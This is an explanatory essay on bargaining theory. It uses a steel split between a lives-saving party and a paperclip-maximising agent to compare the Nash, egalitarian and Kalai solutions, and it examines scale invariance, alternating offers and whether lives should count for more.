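# Fairness and bargaining between agents whose valued outcomes differ vastly in scale

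## Bargaining problems, utility and the meanings of scale

In a bargaining problem, two parties can gain by cooperating in more than one way and must agree on which one. Suppose two parties can obtain 100 tonnes of steel if they agree on how to split it. One wants only to save human lives, and each tonne is enough to save one life. The other wants only for paperclips to exist, and each tonne makes a million of them, at about a gram apiece. Without a deal they get no steel, so no lives are saved and no paperclips are made. What would be a fair split?

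Splitting the steel equally has an obvious appeal. It would save 50 people and produce 50 million paperclips. But many readers will find it scandalous that any steel goes to paperclips while people die. On the other hand, the paperclip side had to cooperate too, and without its consent all 100 people would have died.

Questions of this kind belong to bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists had long discussed haggling between a single seller and a single buyer when *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave such situations a general mathematical form. Nash's examples included trade between two states and negotiation between an employer and a union. He idealised the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's tastes.

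### Utility from gambles

Nash's theory starts from each party's utility function, a set of numbers that represents the party's preferences over outcomes and over gambles among them. A ranking can show that someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but not by how much. Gambles make it possible to measure this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the traveller compares a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If the two seem equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale, or at 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

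The traveller's choices don't determine the values 0 and 1, however. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and both sets of numbers fit the same choices. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is more correct.

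The method requires that the agent can rank any two prospects, that its ranking is not circular, and that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, there is a gamble between those two that the agent likes exactly as much as that outcome. The first requirement can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and who may be unable to rank them. This problem does not arise for the parties to the steel deal, because each wants only one kind of thing.

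Gambles alone cannot support a comparison between two agents. Two travellers may both place Bangkok at three quarters even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option. Nash's own example has the same limit. Bill and Jack have no money and swap belongings. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Nash assigns numbers under which the trade raises the utility of Bill's possessions from 12 to 24 and of Jack's from 6 to 11. He warns that these numbers are arbitrary, so they do not show that Bill got the better of the trade. If all of Jack's numbers are multiplied by ten, the same trade gives Jack a gain of 50 and Bill a gain of 12. Saying that one agent gained more than the other is an interpersonal comparison, which requires some assumption beyond the two utility functions.

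### The steel example as a graph

Suppose for now that both sides have linear value, so value grows in proportion to resources without limit. The lives side is then indifferent between saving 50 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 100, and the paperclip side is indifferent between 50 million paperclips for certain and an even chance of 100 million. The number of lives saved can therefore serve as one side's utility function and the number of paperclips as the other's. Each possible deal is a point on a graph with lives on the horizontal axis and paperclips on the vertical axis.

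The point (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Disagreement can also do damage. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), two people who claim the same bottle of wine fight over it, and each scores −1, which is worse than if both had left it alone. Since the zero of a utility function is arbitrary, Nash places it at the disagreement point for each agent. An agent's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, so Bill gained 12 and Jack 5. In the steel example, utility and gain are equal.

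The feasible set is every pair of utilities that the two sides could reach together, including by lottery. Here it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100 million). Its sloping edge is the Pareto frontier, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. Along this edge, each additional life means a million fewer paperclips. Points below the edge waste steel. The ideal point combines the most that each side could get while leaving the other no worse off than without a deal. That is 100 lives and 100 million paperclips, which would take 200 tonnes of steel, so it lies well outside the triangle.

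Lotteries matter more when the goods can't be divided easily. Suppose the steel came as one block that had to go to one side or the other. Without a lottery, only two deals would be worth considering, at opposite ends of the frontier. With one, the parties could agree to give the block to the lives side with probability p, which is worth 100p lives to that side and 100(1 − p) million paperclips to the other. As p runs from 0 to 1, these lotteries trace out the whole frontier. This is why theorists can take the feasible set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Nash expressly allowed that a fair bargain might be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

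The triangle's proportions carry no information because they depend on the unit used to count paperclips. The triangle is a million times taller than it is wide when the unit is one paperclip, and its two legs are equal when the unit is a million paperclips. Changing the unit does not change the steel, the parties or their preferences.

### Five things that can differ in scale

Someone who remarks that lives and paperclips "differ vastly in scale" may have any of five differences in mind.

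| What differs | Example | Where it enters the formal problem |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers on a utility function | The paperclip side scores 1 for each paperclip, or 1 for each million. | Nowhere: the preferences are the same. |
| How many wanted things a unit of resource makes | A tonne of steel saves one person or makes a million paperclips. | In the physical outcomes behind each point. |
| How fast value diminishes | An office has no use for more than ten thousand paperclips, while a collector wants every one. | In the curve of the frontier. |
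| How much each side contributes or controls | One side brings the mine and the workers, the other only a permit. | In the disagreement point or the feasible set, if at all. |
| How much an outcome matters morally | One rescued person matters more than a warehouse full of paperclips. | Nowhere. |

Any one of these can change without the other four changing. If the paperclip side starts counting in millions, its unit changes but no steel moves. If a new machine draws finer wire, so that a tonne makes ten million paperclips, the yield changes, but the paperclip side's value is still linear, it contributes as much to the deal as before, and a paperclip is no more important than it was. The two changes are easy to confuse on the graph because, with linear value, a higher yield stretches the vertical axis just as a smaller unit does.

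Diminishing value bends the frontier in a way that no change of unit can. Suppose that the lives side valued 50 certain rescues the same as a four-in-five chance of 100. Half of the steel would then give it 80 per cent of its maximum utility instead of 50, and the frontier would bulge outwards. Multiplying an agent's utilities by a constant can neither create such a bulge nor flatten one, because it turns a straight frontier into another straight frontier. A tonne would still save one person, and no one's life would have become less important. If a rescue service has only twenty people to reach, it has no use for a twenty-first tonne, but the twentieth person still matters as much as the first.

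Contribution is easy to overlook because the formal problem contains only a feasible set and a disagreement point. If one side did 99 per cent of the digging but could get no steel alone, the triangle would be unchanged and the disagreement point would still be zero. A theorist who thinks the digging should count must bring it in from outside the formal problem. But if the lives side could get 30 tonnes alone, the disagreement point would move to 30 lives and no paperclips, even though neither side's preferences nor the yield of a tonne had changed.

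Yields do not measure moral importance. If they were reversed, so that a tonne saved a million people or made a single paperclip, a life would still matter more than a paperclip by as much as it did before. Utility functions do not measure it either, because they record what an agent wants, and an agent can consistently want trivial or wicked things. One could choose units that reflect importance, for instance by scoring a life at a billion and a paperclip at one, but that choice would need a moral defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who use game theory hold that any account which privileges one representation of the agents' utilities builds in moral judgements.

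### Predicting a bargain and judging it

Competing rules for picking a point on the frontier include the Nash solution, the egalitarian solution of equal gains and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of the leading candidates is clearly best, since each lacks some property one could plausibly want in a fair procedure. There is also a prior disagreement about whether such a rule is meant to predict what rational bargainers will agree on or to state which division would be just.

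Nash's wording allows his solution to be read as an account of either rational agreement or fairness. He describes it as the amount of satisfaction each party "should expect to get", and also as representing the deals that the two might accept as "fair bargains". Yet he justifies equal utilities for parties in symmetrical positions by their equal bargaining skill, which is a fact about negotiators rather than a moral principle. His method does not decide between the readings either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explain, Nash analysed bargaining both axiomatically, through the formal properties an outcome should have, and strategically, through the outcomes a bargaining process could reach. The same theorem follows whether one defends an axiom as a feature of rational agreement or as a demand of fairness.

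In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used bargaining theory to divide playing time between Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke has the opposite preference. If talks break down, both play. This hurts Matthew less, which gives him what the literature calls a threat advantage. Braithwaite calculated that Matthew should get 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

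John Rawls, in his article *Justice as Fairness* (1958), replied, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." If Matthew were a jazz drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke were a violinist who played sonatas, the same analysis would make it fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls objected to taking the parties' preferences and relative positions as given and then calling the result fair. He did not dispute the mathematics, which he accepted as an account of how rational egoists might behave. In his own account, people commit themselves in advance to principles that will bind them in circumstances they cannot foresee, so nobody can tailor a principle to a present advantage. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his later requirement that the conditions of a fair agreement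 eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

Philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, such as David Gauthier, see more merit in the bargaining approach. For them a social contract is a set of rules that leaves each party better off than it would be without the contract. This is a good reason to reject any deal that leaves someone below the disagreement point, but a weaker reason to let the stronger party take more of the gains above that point, since Luke and Matthew would both gain from many other divisions of the evenings.

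The dispute becomes more serious when a party can choose how much harm a breakdown will do. Nash's original model excluded this by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. Anyone predicting the outcome of such a negotiation has to consider the threats, though Rawls would deny that they affect what is fair.

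Some theorists doubt that prediction and justice are so far apart. In *Bargaining and fairness*, Binmore traces the human sense of fairness to food-sharing among animals, which he treats as an implicit bargain to insure one another against hunger. He arrives at a structure for fair bargains close to the one Rawls proposed. If he is right, bargaining helps explain why people have the norms they do, though an unjust norm could have arisen in the same way. Even a rule that everyone endorsed might also poorly predict what real claimants would do, because a bargaining problem usually has many stable outcomes, some better for one side and some for the other.

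In the steel example, neither side has a threat advantage like Matthew's, since a breakdown leaves each with the worst outcome on its own scale and also leaves 100 people dead. Someone forecasting the talks would want to know whether the prospect of these deaths makes the lives side more anxious to settle, and so easier to push into concessions, but the graph doesn't capture such anxiety when value is linear on both sides. It also doesn't show whether 100 lives give that side a claim to more of the steel, which matters for judging the result.

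## Human lives against paperclips

The true prisoner's dilemma is a more extreme thought experiment than the steel example. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with an agent from another universe, which wants only paperclips in its own universe and can make them from S. Each side then gets one chance to seize an extra share of S, but doing so destroys some of it. The two have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

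| | Paperclip side cooperates | Paperclip side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side can cooperate by leaving the extra share alone or defect by seizing it. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does: humans save a billion more people, and the paperclip side gets one more paperclip. But if both defect, they end up with a billion lives and one paperclip, although both would prefer two billion lives and two paperclips.

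The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two arrested confederates each choose whether to testify against the other, and the stakes are years in prison. That story works only if readers pretend not to care about the other prisoner's sentence, which few people can do. They do not need to pretend when the partner's goal is worthless to humans. Suppose the partner instead wanted S to cure its own people, a billion of them for each paperclip in the table. If humans cared about these strangers as much as about each other, they would count four billion lives for mutual cooperation, three billion if only one side defected, and two billion if both did. They would do best to cooperate whatever the partner did, so they would face no dilemma. The paperclip agent, however, feels no pleasure when it gains paperclips and no pain when humans betray it, so the number of human lives can represent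 everything that humans want from the encounter.

Many people would think it right to defect here, even against a partner that cooperates, because cooperating would let a billion people die for two paperclips. But if both sides defect, a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated.

If the two sides could make a binding agreement, with mutual defection as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would be the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over mutual defection. Mutual cooperation gains humans a billion lives and the other side one paperclip, so the product is a billion. A deal that favours humans has a smaller product. For example, a lottery with a one-in-ten chance that only humans seize the extra share, and mutual cooperation otherwise, yields an average of 2.1 billion lives and 1.8 paperclips. The gains are 1.1 billion and 0.8, and their product is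 880 million. A lottery that favours the paperclip side by as much has the same product. The Nash solution is therefore mutual cooperation, and it would not change if humans counted lives in billions, because every product would shrink by the same factor.

Without enforcement, each side would still be tempted to break such an agreement. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents who cannot enforce a deal or even communicate, but who reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Two such agents may both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each expects that if it defected, the other would too. But the same reasoning can support any outcome that both prefer to mutual defection, so the agents need a way to settle on one. Treutlein argues that because the Nash solution follows from plausible axioms, it could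 serve as a focal point, an outcome the agents would expect each other to choose without discussion.

### Nash's theorem

Nash looked for properties that any solution should have and proved that only choosing the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains satisfies all of them. Modern accounts, such as *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024), list four. Pareto optimality means that neither agent could do better without the other doing worse. Symmetry means that if the problem looks the same from either side, the agents gain equally. Scale invariance means that multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive constant leaves the chosen outcome unchanged. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the agents would choose a deal from a set, they would also choose it from any subset that contains it.

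Nash numbered only three of these as assumptions about the solution, since his account of utility already included scale invariance. He justified Pareto optimality by each party's wish to get as much as it can. To justify independence of irrelevant alternatives, he imagined two people who would agree on a certain deal if they could choose any deal in the larger set. They should be willing to promise in advance not to try for certain other deals, which would leave them with the smaller set.

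A small change to the steel example helps show how the proof works. Suppose the paperclip side's wire mill can handle only 70 tonnes, so no deal can produce more than 70 million paperclips. The product of the gains is largest at 50 lives and 50 million paperclips.

1. Choose new units, so that 50 lives count as 1 for the lives side and 50 million paperclips count as 1 for the other. The outcome with the largest product is now at (1, 1). By scale invariance, the new units do not affect the solution.

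2. Show that the two gains never add up to more than 2. Suppose they did at some feasible outcome, such as (3, 0). The parties could then agree on a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of (3, 0) and otherwise (1, 1). That would be worth 1.2 to one side and 0.9 to the other, with a product of 1.08. But no product can exceed 1, because (1, 1) has the largest. The same argument excludes any other outcome with a sum above 2, as long as its chance in the lottery is small enough.

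3. Enlarge the feasible set until it is symmetric, without crossing the line where the gains add up to 2. Here it is enough to put back the deals that the mill excluded, which restores the original triangle. In the general case, Nash drew a large square with one side on the line. Symmetry requires equal gains and Pareto optimality requires a point on the line, so the solution of the enlarged problem is (1, 1).

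4. Take the extra deals away again. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the solution is still (1, 1), or 50 lives and 50 million paperclips.

The last step is the most contentious, because the mill's limit reduces what the paperclip side could hope for but not what it gets. Critics have long disputed the axiom behind it. The other steps assume little more than that lotteries are possible and units are arbitrary.

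### The steel by product and by sum

In the original example, if the side that values lives gets x tonnes, it saves x people and the other side makes 100 − x million paperclips. The product x(100 − x) is largest when x is 50, so the Nash solution is 50 lives and 50 million paperclips. Nash likewise found that two parties whose utility is roughly linear in money should make equal profits.

Someone might prefer to add the gains instead. The results depend on how one counts paperclips.

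| Steel for the lives side | Lives | Paperclips | Product (lives × millions of paperclips) | Sum, if each paperclip counts as 1 | Sum, if 10 million paperclips count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 million | 0 | 100,000,000 | 10 |
| 50 tonnes | 50 | 50 million | 2,500 | 50,000,050 | 55 |
| 60 tonnes | 60 | 40 million | 2,400 | 40,000,060 | 64 |
| 100 tonnes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

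If each paperclip counts as 1, giving all the steel to the paperclip side and letting 100 people die produces the largest sum. If the unit is ten million paperclips, giving all the steel to the lives side does. If the unit is a million, every division along the frontier has the same sum, so maximizing the sum doesn't favor any of them. Changing the unit from a million paperclips to one raises the even split's product from 2,500 to 2.5 billion, but it multiplies every other division's product by the same factor, so the even split still has the largest product.

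In the true prisoner's dilemma, adding raw counts favours humans, because three billion lives and no paperclips make a larger total than two billion lives and two paperclips. This method favours whichever good comes in larger numbers. It also rewards a party for choosing small units, so the paperclip side would have reason to count single paperclips, and the human side might respond by counting heartbeats instead of lives.

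The barter between Bill and Jack is a less extreme case. Helmedag (2018) points out in *Barter, efficiency, and money prices* that the deal with the largest product of gains does not maximise their sum, because it includes a good that the giver values more than the taker. That good is Bill's ball, worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4 instead of 12 and 5, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 and the product would fall from 60 to 56. But the unit for Jack's values is arbitrary. If his numbers were ten times larger, maximising the sum would also favour handing over the ball.

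Scale invariance covers only changes to the unit or zero of a utility function. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* emphasises that any other change can alter the Nash solution, even if the new function ranks outcomes in the same order. Suppose the paperclip agent's utility were the square root of the number of paperclips. It would still prefer more to fewer, but it would be indifferent between 25 million for certain and an even chance of 100 million or none. The Nash solution would then give it only a third of the steel. The square root changes which gambles the agent would accept, not just the unit in which its utility is measured. Whether human bargainers respect scale invariance is a matter for experiments.

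### What a product of gains could mean

It is hard to say what 50 lives multiplied by 50 million paperclips would be. Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, complains that a product of utilities "makes no intrinsic sense at all" and proposes that bargainers put their utilities on a common scale and maximise the sum. In the discussion of that essay, a defender of the sum accepted that maximising it almost always leads to one end of a straight frontier, but did not see this as a fault. Utilities should already reflect attitudes to risk, the defender argued, so the middle is no better than an even chance of either end. This is correct for the steel, since both sides value it linearly. But maximising a sum does not involve a coin toss. If a tonne is worth 1.01 to one side and 1 to the other on the common scale, the first side gets all the steel. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution to sums of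 normalised utilities partly because such sums can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

The product of the two gains increases when a small transfer raises one side's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. When the lives side has 60 tonnes and the paperclip side 40, moving one tonne to the paperclip side lowers the lives side's gain by 1.7 per cent and raises the paperclip side's by 2.5 per cent. At 50 tonnes each, a small transfer changes both gains by the same percentage, and the product is at its peak. Counting crates instead of individual paperclips doesn't change these percentages.

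Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan build a theory of bargaining on such proportions. It rests on Weber's law, a finding in psychology that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the original level. Each player asks for more as long as it would notice the improvement and the other would accept the loss as too small to matter. When both players are equally sensitive and notice very small changes, they reach the Nash solution without needing the axiom of irrelevant alternatives. Less sensitive players may end up elsewhere. But Weber's law describes how people perceive things, and there is no particular reason to expect a paperclip agent to follow it.

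Proportions may matter even to an agent that perceives nothing, because they affect how much risk it is worth taking in a negotiation. Suppose the lives side demands 70 tonnes and offers the other 30, while the paperclip side demands 45 and offers 55. If the lives side held out successfully, it would get 15 tonnes more than the 55 on offer, an increase of 27 per cent. The paperclip side would get 15 more than the 30 on offer, an increase of 50 per cent. In a theory that began with the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, the side with less to gain in proportion to what it could lose gives way, which here means the lives side. Multiplying the two shares in each proposal also gives a larger product for the paperclip side's proposal, 2,475 against 2,100. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that Zeuthen's principle always selects the proposal with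 the larger product. Rasmusen, an economist who has modelled toughness in bargaining, explains even splits in a similar way, arguing that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

Nash's 1953 demand game reaches the same result from simultaneous demands. Each side names an amount of steel and gets it if the two amounts fit within the total. Otherwise neither side gets anything. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 tonnes, such as 90 and 10, is stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. Nash then added a little uncertainty about the total, so that demanding an extra tonne carries a small risk of losing everything. The extra tonne would increase a demand for 10 tonnes by a tenth but a demand for 90 by only about a hundredth, so it is worth the risk only for the side demanding 10. As the uncertainty shrinks,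 the demands that lead to agreement approach the Nash solution.

Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, instead treats the opportunity to bargain as something that can have a utility. That utility depends on the player's attitude to strategic risk, which is the uncertainty of facing another bargainer rather than a lottery. The Nash solution gives this utility for a player who is neutral towards strategic risk.

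### Alternating offers

The best-known strategic support for the Nash solution comes from a model that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. The parties take turns making offers until one is accepted, with no limit on the number of rounds. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a version in which the parties dislike delay with one in which they fear that the talks will break down. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

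Suppose that after each refusal there is a 10 per cent chance that the talks end for good and nobody gets any steel. A party that refuses an offer then has a 90 per cent chance of making the next one, so it should accept nine tenths of what it could obtain as the proposer. The proposer offers exactly that much, 47.4 tonnes, and keeps 52.6, and the other side accepts at once. If the risk is only 1 per cent, the proposer gets 50.25 tonnes and the other side 49.75. As the risk approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches 50 tonnes each. The lives side compares some rescues with a chance of more rescues, and the paperclip side does the same with paperclips, so neither has to compare a life with a paperclip.

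The result also holds when the frontier is curved. The deals that the two sides would propose always have the same product of gains. These deals move closer together as the risk of breakdown falls, and they can meet only at the point on the frontier with the largest product.

If the pressure to agree comes from delay, the split depends on patience instead of boldness. When the bargainers discount future steel at different rates and can make offers in quick succession, the more patient one gets more. In this model, a lives side that discounted the future three times as fast as the paperclip side would get 25 tonnes instead of 50, halving the number of people it saves. The lives side could be the more impatient one because its patients may be dying while the talks continue.

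The right disagreement point also depends on how a side could get resources without a deal. Suppose again that the lives side could get 30 tonnes without the paperclip side. If it would receive them when negotiations broke down by accident, they belong in the disagreement point. The remaining 70 tonnes are then split equally, and the lives side ends up with 65. But if it can get the 30 tonnes only by walking out, its threat to leave isn't credible, because it expects 50 by staying, so the 30 tonnes don't affect the split. With an outside offer of 70 tonnes, the threat would be credible, and the paperclip side would have to match the offer and keep 30 for itself.

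These results depend on the rules of negotiation. If each party loses a fixed amount with every round of delay, and the amounts differ, the party that loses less can take everything or nearly everything. Hervé Moulin devised a procedure in which the parties first bid for the right to propose, and it leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. So the support for the Nash solution is strongest where neither side controls the procedure and the main danger is that talks collapse. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. A critic can accept the alternating-offers model's explanation of why a product of gains might matter to bargainers and still think that the lives side deserves more steel.

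### Whether a life should count for more

Suppose two rescue services share 100 tonnes of steel, and each can save one person per tonne from a different group of 100. If paperclips are counted in millions, this problem has the same graph as the earlier example, in which one side saves lives and the other makes paperclips. A scale-invariant rule must therefore treat the two problems alike, and the Nash solution gives each side 50 tonnes in both. That division saves 100 people when both sides are rescue services, but only 50 when one side makes paperclips. Anyone who thinks this difference should affect the division must reject scale invariance or add something to the theory.

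The usual defence is that utility functions provide no basis for comparing the two sides. But this assumes that the rule may use only the information in those functions, and someone who believes that a life is worth a billion paperclips has more information than that. On that scale, total value is highest when all the steel goes to the lives side. The paperclip side would then have no reason to agree, which is a good argument for giving it some steel, but not for giving it half. Even a single tonne would make a million paperclips, a million more than it would get without a deal.

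Another defence starts behind a veil of ignorance, where people choose a division without knowing which party they will be. A utilitarian would maximise the average of the two utilities, and an egalitarian would maximise the lower of the two. Both rules need a common scale. With raw counts, the average is highest when the paperclip side gets everything, while the egalitarian would leave that side only about 100 grams of steel, enough to make the number of paperclips equal the number of lives. The proposal is to maximise the average logarithm of the gains instead, which is the same as maximising their geometric mean. Multiplying one side's gains by a million only adds a constant to their logarithm, so the best division stays the same. If the chooser is equally likely to be either party, this division is the Nash solution.

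The argument also reconciles the two other rules. If 50 lives and 50 million paperclips both count as 1, no division has a higher sum than the even split, and none gives the worse-off party more. Such units exist for any convex feasible set in which both sides can gain. But finding them requires solving the bargaining problem first, so they are not independent evidence that 50 million paperclips matter as much as 50 lives. A critic who rejects the original division can reject the units for the same reason.

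Using logarithms also needs a defence, because someone who maximises expected utility behind the veil would average the utilities themselves, once a common scale was available. A logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so someone who averages logarithms is being very cautious about turning out to be the party that gets nothing. This caution may be attractive as an ideal of fairness, but it does not follow from the two parties' preferences.

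The veil can also account for moral importance by assigning a higher chance of being the party that matters more. Unequal chances give a weighted Nash solution, which is still scale-invariant but no longer symmetric. If the chance of being on the lives side is 90 per cent, that side gets 90 tonnes. One could argue that the veil should hide which individual one is, rather than which party. If one is equally likely to be any of the 100 people in danger or the one paperclip agent, and the rescuers choose at random whom to save, the geometric rule gives about 99 tonnes to the lives side and one to the paperclip side.

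## Chips, lottery tickets and dollars worth more to one side

Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* describes a negotiation between his own company and a partner 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients at a much lower price, so the two could save $5 million by working together. The partner wanted $4 million of the savings. It argued that the money would be life-changing for the small company, while a firm of its own size would not need to disclose such a sum. Taking $4 million and leaving $1 million for the small company would therefore, it argued, give both roughly the same utility.

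The article does not name the firms, but they were probably Coca-Cola and Honest Tea, a drinks company that Nalebuff co-founded. In *Split the Pie*, Nalebuff (2023) writes that Coca-Cola agreed to buy Honest Tea after three years and to help it with production, distribution and purchasing until then. The partner in the article also eventually bought the company.

The partner's arithmetic is correct if a dollar is worth four times as much to the small company. If each of the small company's dollars counts as 1 and each of the partner's as a quarter, then the small company's $1 million and the partner's $4 million both count as 1 million. The partner could have used the same reasoning to ask for more. If the importance of a dollar fell in proportion to a company's size, equal gains would leave the small company with about $2,500 of the $5 million.

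Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up 80 per cent. The reply was based on what each side would sacrifice compared with keeping the whole saving. If the partner received only $1 million, it would give up $4 million and the small company would give up $1 million. These sacrifices are also equal, because a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the partner. The same comparison of what a dollar is worth to each company therefore supports a four-to-one split in favour of either one. Maximising total utility would give the small company everything. The Nash solution does not compare the value of a dollar between the companies and gives each $2.5 million.

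Nalebuff thinks that any argument for equal gains can be turned into one for equal sacrifices. He notes, however, that talks can break down and leave both sides with no gain, whereas the two sides usually cannot both get their ideal result. So gains are at least measured from an outcome that could happen. But this doesn't justify giving a company more money because it is harder to please.

In *Split the Pie*, Nalebuff splits the dollars that an agreement adds equally, regardless of how much they matter to each side. Anju can earn 1 per cent on $5,000 and Bharat 2 per cent on $20,000, but together they can earn 3 per cent on the whole $25,000, which brings in $750 instead of $450. Since neither can get the extra $300 alone, each receives half of it, so Anju ends up with $200 and Bharat with $550. If they split the $750 in proportion to their savings, Anju would get only $150. The equal split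 is a good answer to a party that claims more because it is bigger, but it doesn't address the partner's argument that a dollar was worth less to it.

When the frontier is straight, the Nash solution is the same whether one starts from gains or from sacrifices. Nalebuff shows that the two results can differ when the frontier bends. In his example, Abe and Bea share a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe wants only two thirds. The Nash solution gives each of them half a serving, which is 75 per cent of what Abe wants and 50 per cent of what Bea wants. Applying Nash's axioms to sacrifices instead gives Abe a third of the serving and Bea two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both of them 60 per cent of what they want, whether one starts from gains or from sacrifices. In reply, *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) proposes another version of the axiom of irrelevant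 alternatives, which allows an extension of the Nash solution to give the same result from both starting points too.

### Kalai's theorem

The partner was in effect asking for the egalitarian solution, the outcome on the frontier where both sides gain equally in a common measure. In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) studied a wider family of proportional solutions, which keep the two gains in a fixed ratio, such as two to one. The egalitarian solution is the one-to-one case.

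Kalai replaced scale invariance with monotonicity, the requirement that enlarging the feasible set never hurts either side as long as the disagreement point stays the same. The Nash solution violates this requirement. Suppose the wire mill in the steel example could handle only 40 tonnes. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of gains, would then be 60 lives and 40 million paperclips. If a bigger mill opened, the solution would move to 50 lives and 50 million paperclips, so ten more people would die even though the parties had more options.

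The theorem assumes that either side can always throw away some of its gain, so any deal worse than a feasible one is also feasible. Under this assumption, the egalitarian solution is the only one that is symmetric, is monotonic and never selects an outcome that both sides could improve on. Symmetry here means symmetry in the common measure. Dropping it allows other ratios of gains. If both sides must gain something, and multiplying both sides' utilities by the same number must multiply both gains by that number, only the proportional solutions remain.

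The proof that the solution gives equal gains starts with only those deals in which neither side gets more than 50, counting paperclips in millions. These deals form a square that is symmetric between the two sides, so the solution must give equal gains. The corner, with 50 lives and 50 million paperclips, is the only equal-gain deal in the square that can't be improved for both sides, so it is the solution. When the remaining deals from the triangle are added, monotonicity ensures that neither side ends up with less than 50. There is only enough steel for both to have 50, so the solution stays the same. The same argument works for any feasible set in which the point of equal gains lies on the Pareto frontier.

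If that point is not on the Pareto frontier, the rule can be wasteful. With the 40-tonne mill, equal gains mean 40 lives and 40 million paperclips, which leaves 20 tonnes of steel unused. That steel could save 20 more people without reducing paperclip production. Kalai's conditions allow this waste because they exclude only outcomes that *both* sides could improve on. Giving the spare steel to the lives side would avoid the waste, but that side would then save 60 people with the 40-tonne mill and only 50 with the large one. A symmetric rule therefore either wastes the steel or leaves the lives side worse off with the large mill.

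### Equal numbers of what?

Suppose one life is worth k paperclips, and the lives side gets x tonnes of steel. Its gain is then worth kx paperclips, and the other side's gain is 1,000,000 × (100 − x) paperclips. These are equal when x is 100,000,000 / (k + 1,000,000). The table gives the result for several values of k, along with the number of lives saved if the two sides instead make equal sacrifices. Fractions of a life stand for a chance of saving someone.

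| One life counts as much as | Equal gains: lives | Equal gains: paperclips | Equal sacrifices: lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 paperclip | 99.9999 | 99.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 paperclips | 99.9 | 99,900 | 0.1 |
| 1 million paperclips | 50 | 50 million | 50 |
| 1 billion paperclips | 0.1 | 99.9 million | 99.9 |

Under the equal-gains rule, the more paperclips a life is counted as worth, the fewer lives are saved. With raw counts, nearly all the steel goes to saving people. Many readers would welcome that result, but it comes from counting a life as worth no more than one paperclip. If a life counts as much as a box of a million paperclips, the steel is split equally. If a life counts as much as a billion paperclips, equal gains leave the lives side with a one-in-ten chance of saving a single person.

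This makes the egalitarian solution awkward for someone who believes that lives matter more than paperclips. If each life has a high value, the lives side needs very little steel to reach any given level of gain, and the rule gives the rest to the paperclip side. Equalising sacrifices would instead give the lives side most of the steel, and maximising the total would give it all of the steel. So besides agreeing on how much a life is worth, the parties have to agree on whether to equalise anything and, if so, what.

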